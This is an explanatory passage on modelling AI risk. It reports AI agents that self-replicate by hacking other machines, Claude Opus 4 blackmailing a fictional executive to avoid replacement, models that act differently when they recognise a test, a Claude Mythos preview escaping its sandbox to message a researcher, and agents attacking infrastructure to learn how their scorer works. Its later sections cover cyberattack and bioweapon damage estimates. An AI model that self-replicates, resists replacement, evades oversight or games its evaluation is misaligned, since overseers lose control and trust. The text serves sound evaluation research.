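Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a much smaller test and extrapolated much further from it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told an agent on one machine to break into another, copy a language model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 (81%) of the 36 runs it did not refuse. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes.

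Palisade also published a simulator that chains such copies together. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, it uses the measured times and success rates and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which the researchers call an upper limit and not a realistic baseline.

Growing from one copy to 13,000 takes log₂ 13,000 = 13.7 doublings. Over 12 hours, that implies a doubling time of 720/13.7, or about 53 minutes. This figure follows from the measurements. If every copy makes one attempt per 45 minutes, the middle of the measured range, and 81% of attempts succeed, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 per round. Sixteen rounds fit into 12 hours, and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,300.

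The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the time per copy. With 60 minutes per attempt, the same calculation gives about 1,200 copies, and with 30 minutes it gives 1.5 million. So 13,000 is not a strict upper limit, even within the measured range. It is high mainly because the simulator leaves out everything that would slow the agents down.

A finite pool of targets and a removal rate can be added with the SIS equation, written here for the number of copies N:

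dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − γN

K is the number of vulnerable machines, γ is the rate at which people remove copies, and r is 0.79 per hour, which corresponds to the 53-minute doubling time. The table gives the number of copies after 12 hours.

| Vulnerable machines | No removal | Copies last 6 hours on average | Copies last 2 hours on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 13,000 | 1,800 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 5,700 | 1,400 | 32 |
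| 1,000 | 930 | 540 | 30 |

Removing copies slows growth from the start, and the population shrinks if copies last less than 76 minutes on average. A finite pool affects growth only once the copies have taken much of it.

Experts disagree about whether defenders could be that quick. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of 10 days for companies, which would leave about 12,400 copies after 12 hours if copies lasted that long on average. But that median describes ordinary intrusions. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be very noticeable. He also compares many such test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues anticipate the first point, noting that large model transfers are routine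 in companies that run AI systems. Those are also the companies whose machines could host a copy, so both points may be right, for different networks.

The agents in the experiment also knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues did not test whether agents could find reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, which they think is probably the main bottleneck in the real world. If the search took five hours per copy, only two full rounds would fit in 12 hours, and there would then be about three agents.

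The headline figure of 13,000 copies also assumes that every copy performs as well as Opus. Opus cannot copy itself, because Anthropic does not release its weights, so it installed an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own runs when it did not refuse. If one Opus agent kept working at 81% and all the Qwen copies worked at 19%, there would be about 65 copies after 16 rounds. The researchers tested Opus partly to estimate what open models will be able to do once they catch up, and the substitution makes sense for that purpose. The figure therefore describes a future model that is as capable as Opus and has weights available to copy.

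### A large model installing a small one

A study that Anthropic published in October 2026 also used one model to install another. Zhou and Freeman (2026) ask in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether AI could spread across cheap household devices such as TV boxes. They warn that an AI that did so would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off.

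Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the main replication test. The researchers set up eight emulated Android devices in Google's cloud and deliberately left a way into them. GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, directed the spread. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. On each device it reached, it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about 93 times smaller. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the emulated devices were too small to run it.

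Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, whereas the feared replicator would have no such central point. The experiment shows that a capable model can direct the installation of small models, but the small models did not direct anything themselves. No other open model the researchers tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2.

Zhou and Freeman state several of these limits themselves. They call their evaluations simplified and report that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. They warn that small models will match GLM-5.2's current ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that the tests left out some security steps. These limits make the present risk look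 larger than it is, but they are little help in judging whether the forecast is right.

In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, calls the term "self-replicating" "somewhat of a misnomer" because the design splits a model across several machines and no machine receives a complete copy. He expects real attackers to install a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. He notes that the emulated devices were trivial to break into. Bailey expects self-replicating models to appear eventually, but he considers their form and consequences an open question.

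His point about complete copies is a weaker objection than it sounds. The Toronto worm did not need a language model on every machine either, since copies on machines without a GPU could send queries to machines that had one. A spread model depends mainly on whether each captured machine helps capture others, and a language model split across 15 machines could meet that condition. In Anthropic's test, the reasoning came from outside, so the captured machines did not have to help capture others.

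Zhou and Freeman also ran models on real devices, which makes the speed of such a replicator easier to examine. Fifteen TV boxes costing about $55 each jointly ran a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. Based on the speeds measured on these boxes, the researchers estimate that the replicator would take 71 to 150 hours to prepare a new host with that model, and 28 to 51 hours with a smaller one.

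Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take 6,300 agent-years even at 28 hours each, and treats this as a sign that the threat is remote. But agent-years measure total work, not elapsed time. If every captured device helped infect others, reaching two million would take only 21 doublings, or about 24 days. Like Palisade's simulator, the 24-day estimate wrongly assumes that every attempt succeeds, targets are always available and no copy is ever lost.

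Losses matter much more when the population doubles more slowly. With a doubling time of 28 hours, copies must last 40 hours on average for the population to grow, but with a doubling time of 150 hours, they must last nine days. A device that somebody restarts or unplugs every few days could therefore be a poor host even if nobody suspects an infection. An experiment on emulators that run without interruption can't show how often people would restart or unplug real devices.

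### Parts that pass separately

Unlike the experiments described so far, which connected several steps, benchmarks often test each step separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a company, installing them on other computers, and continuing to run there for a long time. It tests these abilities with 86 tasks in 20 families. The researchers concluded that none of the five models they tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded on many of the parts.

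One of those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, according to Air and colleagues. A task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. If attempts are independent, a 50% chance of success over ten attempts means each attempt succeeds only 6.7% of the time. An agent that has to pass four such steps, with one attempt at each, will succeed about once in 50,000 tries. If it can attempt each step ten times, it will succeed about once in 16. A modeler therefore needs to know whether a failed attempt can be repeated. It usually can be in a test, but on a real network a failure may alert somebody or use up the agent's money.

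Multiplying the rates also assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. But an agent that is good at one step may be good at all of them, or the runs that pass one step may be the ones that fail another. If four steps each succeed half of the time, the chance that all four succeed in the same run can be anything from 0% to 50%, and the separate scores are not enough to narrow that range.

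Air and colleagues measured both a part and the whole. The table excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

A test of hacking alone would rank Opus 4 slightly above Opus 4.6, yet Opus 4.6 produced working copies more than ten times as often. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had its largest loss between two steps, when it gained control of the target in 30 runs but launched the second agent, meant to do the copying, in only 15. Later failures typically came from transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of room for text. A separate copying test would give the agent a fresh start with everything it needs, so it could easily miss both problems.

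When models pass tests of the separate parts, the whole chain can look more likely than it is. When they fail one part, the chain can look less likely than it is, because an agent may have a way around that part. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public site instead of copying them from its own machine. A low score on getting weights out of a company would be irrelevant to an agent that uses a public model. Poor supporting software can also hide an ability. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations underestimated small models for this reason, and their 88% copying rate depended on tools they built for the worm.

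Testing one part of a system separately is less of a problem when only one of several attempts has to succeed. In the main FakeCorp runs, the worm's language model ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the imitation network. Guan and colleagues tested separately whether the worm could install its own model on a captured GPU machine, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. FakeCorp had five such machines. If the worm captured all five and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one successful installation would be 99.7%, so the worm would probably have had a model to run on. However, a single machine might have been too slow to serve 20 copies of the worm, and the researchers say their propagation times may be optimistic.

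A run from start to finish can address the limits of separate testing. Air and colleagues launched Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented machine in Canada, and it copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further help. All three targets had planted weaknesses. The run shows that a chain is possible under those conditions, but not how often it would succeed. At the one-in-three success rate in the table, three hops in a row would succeed once in 27 tries on average.

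### Systems that notice the test

A language model, unlike a diskette virus, can sometimes detect that it is running in a test environment, and it may act differently as a result. Because of this *evaluation awareness*, a test network or simulation can copy the machines, tasks and defenders perfectly and still fail to reproduce how the model would behave in the real system.

Needham and colleagues (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen test is rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real case. Random guessing scores 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human baseline scored 0.92.

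Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If a model behaved this way, recognized half of all tests and never mistook real use for a test, an evaluator would measure a blackmail rate of about 31% when the rate in real use was 55%. But the experiment did not assign these beliefs at random, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways that could explain part of the gap.

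A clean test record can be hard to interpret if models recognize when they are being tested. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models became much more capable of it. The models may have had no inclination to replicate, or they may have had one but recognized every test and held back.

Refusals raise a similar problem. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of Palisade's runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third. Refusals depended partly on how the prompt described the task, and several descriptions presented it as some kind of test. Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their main success rates, which is sensible for measuring what a model can do. But neither those success rates nor the refusal rates show how often a model would carry out the task outside the test.

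Test conditions don't always make systems look safer. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how their scorer worked, and ordinary work would not have given them that reason to attack.

Using material from real deployment can reduce the problem. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had newer models write fresh replies, and checked those replies for misconduct. One behavior they found, which a test author is unlikely to have thought of looking for, was GPT-5.1 using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

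Replayed conversations contain fewer artificial clues, but they stop being realistic after the new reply, since the original user was answering a different model. Actions are harder to replay than text. A researcher can't let an agent send the same payment twice, so they have to go back to simulating the outside world. Real traffic also contains few opportunities for rare harms. Ruling out a rate above one in a million, at 95% confidence, takes about three million independent conversations with no cases.

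### When the isolation fails

Researchers who run a dangerous test also rely on a model of the test itself, in which nothing inside can affect anything outside. This assumption failed in the Hugging Face incident. Earlier in 2026, according to Anthropic's account as reported by Futurism, a preview version of Claude Mythos left its test environment, gained internet access and messaged a researcher's phone.

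Testers who wrongly assume that a test network is isolated will underestimate the risk, because they overlook the harm the evaluation itself can cause. Their results may also be wrong. An agent that reaches the internet may find answers or tools that the testers meant to withhold, and its score will then overstate what it can do without them.

Guan and colleagues planned for such failures. On several occasions, their worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so they placed every containment measure outside the virtual machines, where the worm had no access, and checked the machines directly instead of trusting the worm's logs.

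Suppose a test network has four layers of containment that are described as independent but rely on the same host system or its supporting services. If each layer failed in 1% of runs and the failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 100 million runs. But if a single configuration error disabled all of them once in 1,000 runs, that error would account for almost all of the risk of a joint failure, and a fifth layer on the same host would hardly help. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any evaluation whose safeguards share a component.

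Stronger isolation usually makes a test less realistic. AISI deliberately left internet access on in its 122 cyber-testing runs, which made the test environment more realistic but also meant the agents could affect outside systems. Guan and colleagues compromised by setting up a store of previously downloaded software that the worm could use as if it were an internet connection. The worm could still install what it needed, but only if the researchers had stored it beforehand.

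## Estimating damage from test scores

A test can show that an AI system is able to break into a certain kind of computer. The real-world damage also depends on how many people use the system for attacks, how often they try, whom they target, and what a successful attack costs the victim. Pathway models combine these factors into an expected loss. Hardly anyone has measured the factors, so most of the numbers come from expert judgment.

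### From attempts to expected loss

In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organization that works on AI risk management, published a general method and nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define the risk in each scenario as a product:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

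The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack. The modelers first estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then how AI help would change each one. Keeping the factors separate can show whether AI adds to the damage mainly by bringing in new attackers or by making existing ones more successful.

Experts give a best guess and a range for each factor. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible losses.

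In the earlier example, 200 attempts a year, a 2% chance of success and $1 million per success gave an expected loss of $4 million a year. Suppose these inputs are best guesses, and each true value has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of its guess, with lognormal errors. The simulated loss then has a 90% range of $0.6 million to $27 million. Its average is $7.8 million, so multiplying the best guesses would understate the expected loss by almost half. The average is higher because high draws add more to it than low draws take away.

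This calculation assumes that the errors in the three inputs are unrelated. If one mistaken belief, say about how skilled criminals are, pushed all three in the same direction by the same factor, the range would widen to between $0.15 million and $108 million, and the average would rise to $30 million. SaferAI's simulation partly addresses this by running separately for each expert before pooling the results, so it combines one expert's high figures with that same expert's other figures. But it still treats the inputs from each expert as independent.

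### How a benchmark score becomes a parameter

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine scenarios, each with its own type of attacker, target and attack. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking tactics. They measure AI ability with the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them.

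For each step, the experts estimate how likely the attacker is to succeed with help from an AI system that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. They do this for several levels of difficulty, which gives a curve relating benchmark score to the chance of success. When a developer releases a new AI system, a modeler can use its score to read the chance of success off the curve without consulting the experts again.

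Once an AI system solves every task in the benchmark, further progress can't change the estimate, however much it helps attackers. Some experts also told the SaferAI team that the benchmark task they had been given had little to do with the step they were supposed to judge.

In a Delphi study, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They agreed more closely on probabilities than on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their estimates of AI's effect also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable systems.

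The team also prompted language models to simulate experts. The models gave probabilities close to the human ones, but they often gave much lower estimates of AI's effect on quantities. Their estimates of total risk were therefore lower than the humans', and the gap grew with task difficulty. They also expressed less uncertainty than the humans, especially about highly capable AI.

There are no outcomes that could show which group was closer to the truth. The agreement on probabilities is weak evidence that either group is right, since the language models may have learned from the same reports the humans read. The simulated experts' narrow ranges are no more reassuring, because experts simulated by one language model share a source of error and so don't count as independent opinions.

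The human study covered only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the estimates of AI's effect appear to come from simulated experts, with one human expert checking them for implausible values. Murray and colleagues report that the AI systems available at the time increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and that no single factor accounted for most of the increase. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that other experts can dispute specific estimates.

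### Five steps at 50%

As with the replication benchmarks, multiplying the success rates of separate steps gives the correct overall rate only if the steps are independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and half of all attempts pass each one. If the steps are independent, about 3% of attempts (0.5⁵) succeed, but if the same half pass every step, 50% succeed.

Real attackers probably fall in between. If half of them are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, and the other half pass each step 10% of the time, the average pass rate for each step is still 50%. But about 30% of attempts would succeed, more than nine times as many as the independent calculation predicts.

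Assuming that the steps are independent can distort the estimated effect of AI even more. Suppose AI raises the unskilled attackers' chance at each step from 10% to 50% and doesn't change the skilled attackers' chance. The average for each step rises from 50% to 70%. A modeler who multiplies the averages would conclude that AI raises the overall success rate from 3% to 17%, more than fivefold. The true rate rises only from 29.5% to 31.1%, because the unskilled attackers still rarely complete all five steps.

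SaferAI's scenarios reduce the problem by specifying the type of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, so experts don't have to average over all attackers. But skill still varies within each type. It would be better to ask how likely an attacker *who has passed the earlier steps* is to pass this one. In the example, the correct answers would be 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, which multiply to the true 30%. These questions are harder to answer because the expert has to judge how many unskilled attackers have already failed.

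### When attackers and defenders react

After SaferAI presented the cyber models for public discussion, one critic objected that they leave out how people react. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more criminals will try it. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defense and governments may intervene.

These reactions can matter as much as the direct effect of AI. In the $4 million example, an AI system that doubles the chance of success doubles the expected loss to $8 million. If the higher profits also double the number of attempts, the loss is $16 million. If defenders then improve until the success rate is back down to 2%, the loss falls to $8 million, plus whatever the defenders spent.

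The critic suggested asking experts directly how much total damage they expect, since a thoughtful expert would allow for such reactions. SaferAI's researchers had argued that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic replied that if experts agree on every input but disagree on the total, they must disagree about the model, and multiplying their answers in a model someone else chose only hides that disagreement.

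The researchers said the biggest drawback of their models for now is probably that they are static. They could link the number of attacks to profits with copulas, functions that make separate variables move together. But experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates could cancel out the benefit of adding the links. The researchers were not convinced that asking experts directly for a total would work better. Experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, and each might imagine a different scenario when estimating a total. A total also doesn't show where the risk comes from. The researchers would like to check one approach against the other, but so far they have lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

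The detailed model is more useful for choosing which step to defend, but the critic has the better argument about estimating the total loss. A reaction that could double or halve the loss matters more than a few percentage points at one step, and asking experts for the total at least gives them a chance to include that reaction.

### Two worms and a leak

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked experts both kinds of question. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the nonprofit research organization where they work, published the study in July 2026. The study estimates how much AI could add to the damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. It excludes worms that rewrite their own code after release, such as the one Guan and colleagues tested on an artificial network.

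The model's main reference points are two worms from 2017. WannaCry, which came from North Korea, infected about 230,000 systems and caused roughly $1 billion of damage by the GovAI estimate. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, infected about 670,000 and caused roughly $10 billion. Both could have been worse, but a researcher found an accidental kill switch that stopped WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's designers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost about $100 billion.

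Both worms used EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group known as the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. WannaCry followed within a month and NotPetya within eleven weeks. A dataset that runs to 2023 contains no other major worms since 2009, although hackers of modest skill had released many before 2005. Halstead and Righetti infer that the main bottleneck is an "elite exploit", their term for one that gives an attacker extensive control over widely used software without any action by the victim.

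The same events also suggest a second bottleneck, which is turning an exploit into a damaging worm. After the leak, anyone could have used EternalBlue. The survey respondents estimated that there were about a million hobbyist hackers and 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, yet both of the destructive worms came from states. Even the North Korean team's code was full of errors. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that building such a worm takes considerable skill, but judge it much easier than developing the exploit.

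Their model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For class i, the annual chance of an attack, pᵢ, is the chance that the class is able to launch a worm multiplied by the chance that someone in it is willing to. The expected damage from the first major attack is then

(1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)) × damage per attack

where the product ∏(1 − pᵢ) is the chance that no class attacks.

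The table gives the estimated chance that at least one attacker in a class would be willing. The last column comes from putting the published medians for ability and willingness into the formula, assuming no further progress in AI. Those figures are rough because the medians for different questions can come from different people.

| Source of estimates | Criminal groups willing | Mid-level cyber states willing | Leading cyber states willing | Implied chance of an attack per year |
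|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti | 4% | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Median of 4 experts | 60% | 57% | 35% | 38% |
| Median of 13 superforecasters | 90% | 18% | 5% | 26% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments. Halstead and Righetti find broad agreement on the order of magnitude of the risk, but these baseline chances differ by a factor of nine, mostly because the estimates of willingness differ. The dataset provides a weak check, since it contains no major worm from 2018 to 2023. The chance of six such years in a row would be 6% at the experts' rate, 17% at the superforecasters' rate and 77% at the GovAI rate. This favors the lowest estimate, although the dataset would miss smaller worms.

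### What the worm survey measured

The survey asked respondents to suppose a study had found that access to the most advanced AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. It also asked them to assume that anyone could download the AI without safeguards. Under these conditions, the median estimate of total annual damage from data-damaging worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The median estimated chance of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled.

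These results come from very few people. In mid-2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts replied, and two of the experts completed only a shorter version. In a second wave around the end of the year, 13 superforecasters and four experts replied. The organizers had chosen experts who were easy to reach, and some had commented on earlier drafts of the report. Unlike the experts in SaferAI's study, respondents could not discuss their answers with each other.

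In the pathway model, the expected damage from the first major attack rises by $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The size of this increase depends heavily on whether AI would also help with the second bottleneck. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a moderately skilled hacker who already has an elite exploit has an 8% chance of completing the remaining work. If AI supplies only the exploit, and the formula uses the 25% as these hackers' ability to develop one, the annual chance of an attack rises from 4% to just 6%. If AI also makes the remaining work certain to succeed, the chance is 25%. They point out that an AI system good at one task would probably be good at the other, since both rely on coding ability. A model that raised only one of the two parameters would not account for this overlap.

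Even 25% could be too low. The formula treats all hackers in a class as equally capable. But a quarter of 10,000 to 100,000 people is at least 2,500, and only one of them has to be both able and willing. In retrospect, Halstead and Righetti would have preferred a separate parameter for the number of attackers. Their pathway model could also overstate the damage, because it does not subtract any benefit to defenders, who could use the same AI to find and fix flaws first.

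The model starts from two destructive worms, the leak that preceded them, and the scarcity of major worms in the years around them. High prices for exploits, often millions of dollars, also support the idea that few people can make them. The estimates of willingness, the abilities of mid-level attackers and the effect of AI are judgments. So is the damage per attack, which Halstead and Righetti set themselves rather than asking respondents to estimate it for the pathway model. Even the damage from past worms is uncertain. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) mentions a high-end estimate of $10 billion for WannaCry, ten times the figure in the worm study.

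The survey's baseline is also well above past losses. If damage rises two- to fivefold to reach tens of billions of dollars a year, it must start at no less than a few billion. The two worms together cost about $11 billion, or $0.7 billion a year averaged over 2009 to 2023. The higher figure may still be right, because rare disasters can make up most of the expected loss and still be missing from the record. A $100 billion worm with a 2% chance each year would add $2 billion to the expected annual loss, but 74% of 15-year periods would contain none.

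The median expert expected AI to reach the hypothetical study's level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version of Mythos without safeguards would reach that level. This makes the scenario more likely than when respondents answered, but it is not evidence that the damage estimate is right.

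### How large an effect would show up in loss data

Murray and colleagues suggest that modelers review a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real losses don't change. This works for a tenfold rise, but the increases that matter for policy are much smaller and harder to check, because nobody knows total losses very precisely.

Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime. Published figures ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Their own estimate is about $500 billion, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It consists of $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses and other organizations, and $100 billion of spending on defense.

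Some AI companies have used $100 billion of damage as a threshold for catastrophic harm. AI would reach that threshold by increasing cybercrime costs by 20% from a baseline of about $500 billion. An extra $10 billion would be a 2% increase, and $1 billion, the threshold in California's AI safety law SB 53, would be 0.2%.

The width of the interval comes mostly from extrapolation. The estimate for businesses starts with a UK government survey that asked firms about the cost of their most disruptive incident of the year. Lukosiute and colleagues triple that cost to allow for other incidents, then scale it up to the UK economy and the world. The tripling is a guess, and without it the business total would be a third as large. Affected firms reported roughly 20 attacks a year, and if all of them had cost as much as the worst, the total would be almost seven times the tripled estimate.

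The estimate of losses to individuals is a figure from a US survey of six types of cybercrime, divided by the share of all cybercrime that those types represent. The list of inputs gives this share as 14% for 2024, but the calculation uses the older figure of 30%. Using 14% would raise the estimate from roughly $200 billion to about $440 billion.

Taken at face value, the interval means that cybercrime costs would have to double before they left today's plausible range. Comparing two years with the same method can detect smaller changes, because a wrong multiplier affects both years equally and cancels out, leaving only the errors that differ from year to year. To distinguish a 20% rise from no change at 95% confidence, the standard error of each year's estimate would have to be below about 7%. For a 2% rise, it would have to be below 0.7%.

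The multipliers also change, as the drop from 30% to 14% shows. Even a clear rise would need an explanation. Reported fraud may grow because of cryptocurrency or because more victims come forward. The total includes spending on defense, so it could rise because companies bought more protection, even if criminals stole less.

Single large events are much easier to notice. A $10 billion worm could go unnoticed in the annual total, since it would add only 2%, but nobody would overlook the worm itself. Counting such worms over enough years can test a worm model, but not the claim that AI makes ordinary fraud 2% more costly. For gradual changes like this, Lukosiute and colleagues propose tracking indirect signs, such as AI-written code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in how many people fraud operations employ.

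### One step in the laboratory

Modelers have even less data on losses from biological weapons. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on how likely they are. But the bound is loose. For example, 20 years without an attack would be compatible with an annual chance of up to 14%. Researchers can learn more from a component test, which measures only one step of the pathway.

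This step concerns whether AI helps untrained people carry out laboratory work. By mid-2025, language models were doing well on written biology tests. A modeler who estimated uplift directly from those scores would have predicted a large effect.

Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in February 2026 that tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

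The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 with AI and five out of 76 without it. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate. An approximate 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a 10-percentage-point drop in the completion rate to a 7-point rise. In relative terms, AI could have cut the rate to about a fifth or almost tripled it.

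The trial's implications depend on the pathway model. Murray and colleagues describe one in which Righetti considers what would follow if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. An increase that large lies just outside the trial's interval, though the trial's participants and tasks may not match that scenario. The interval does include a near-tripling of a small chance of success, which would almost triple the expected harm in a model that multiplies its steps. Although the trial is therefore good evidence against estimating uplift directly from written test scores, it is poor evidence that the uplift was negligible.

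It is also weak evidence about today's AI models. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial with models from 2026. A repeat would need to be much larger to settle the question. At a 6.6% completion rate without AI, it would need about 640 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

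## Which checks reveal which faults

The laboratory trial with novices tested one step of a pathway model. A component test like this can show that a parameter is wrong, but not that a step is missing or that the model combines its steps wrongly. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the result with the model's estimate before adding the data. Suppose a modeler assumed that 30% of novices with AI help would finish a task, but only 12 out of 100 do. If the assumption were right, the chance of a result that low would be less than one in 10,000. If the modeler simply averages the two figures and enters 21%, the next reader won't see that the assumption failed.

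Other checks test the whole model, its structure, or the people who built it.

### Scoring a model against outcomes

In a backtest, the modeler fits the model to some of the data and predicts the rest. It helps to compare the predictions with those of a simple rule. For example, a platform records 10, 13, 17 and 22 incidents in four months. A model with 30% monthly growth fits these figures almost perfectly and predicts 29 and 37 for the next two months. The platform then records 23 and 24. The model's predictions are off by 9.5 incidents on average, while repeating the last figure, 22, would have been off by 1.5.

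This check exposes a trend that doesn't last, or a model with so many adjustable parameters that it has fitted noise, but not a change that comes after the test period. The workshop participants Jackson and colleagues consulted warned that sources differ widely on how much damage an incident caused, so a model could pass against one database and fail against another. They also expect that as AI becomes part of ordinary work, modelers will find it hard to identify attacks that people carried out without AI, and will then have no baseline for measuring uplift.

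When a model gives probabilities, the *Brier score* measures how close they came to the outcomes. For each forecast, the evaluator subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the stated probability and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better.

Suppose two of ten platforms have an outbreak. A forecaster who gives every platform a 20% chance gets a Brier score of 0.16. One who gives those two platforms 60% and the others 10% gets a better score, 0.04. The first forecaster was well calibrated, since 20% of the platforms had outbreaks, but could not tell the risky platforms from the safe ones. The Brier score penalizes that failure as well as overconfidence.

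The Brier score works poorly for rare events. Suppose a disaster happens once in 100 years. A model that gave it a 1% chance each year scores 0.0099, and a model that gave it a 0.01% chance scores 0.0100, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100. The models are easier to tell apart by the probability each gives to the whole record. One disaster in a particular year and none in the other 99 is 37 times as likely under the first model as under the second.

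Many risk models produce ranges, and an evaluator can check their *coverage* by counting how often the outcome falls inside. If a modeler publishes 20 independent 90% intervals, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 13 do, the intervals are almost certainly too narrow, since accurate 90% intervals would produce a count that low only about 0.2% of the time. But a modeler can achieve good coverage with intervals too wide to be useful. And 20 intervals for 20 weeks of the same outbreak are not independent, because one mistake about contact rates can make all of them wrong.

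### When nothing has happened

For a catastrophe that has never occurred, the only outcome is a run of years without it. If the chance of the event is p in each period, and periods are independent, the chance of n periods without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To support a claim that the risk is at most 1% a year, a modeler needs about 300 event-free years (299 by the exact formula).

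A system can be under the limit and still fail to meet this standard. If its true risk is 0.5% a year, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of going 300 years without an event, and a single event in that time raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, which is over the limit.

Nobody can watch one platform for 300 years, so a modeler might watch 100 platforms for three. That works if the platforms are alike and fail independently. If they all use the same language model and would fail together, the record amounts to three years, and the upper bound is 63%. Unnoticed events also raise the bound. If people notice only half of all events, it doubles, and the modeler needs 600 years of observation to bring it back down.

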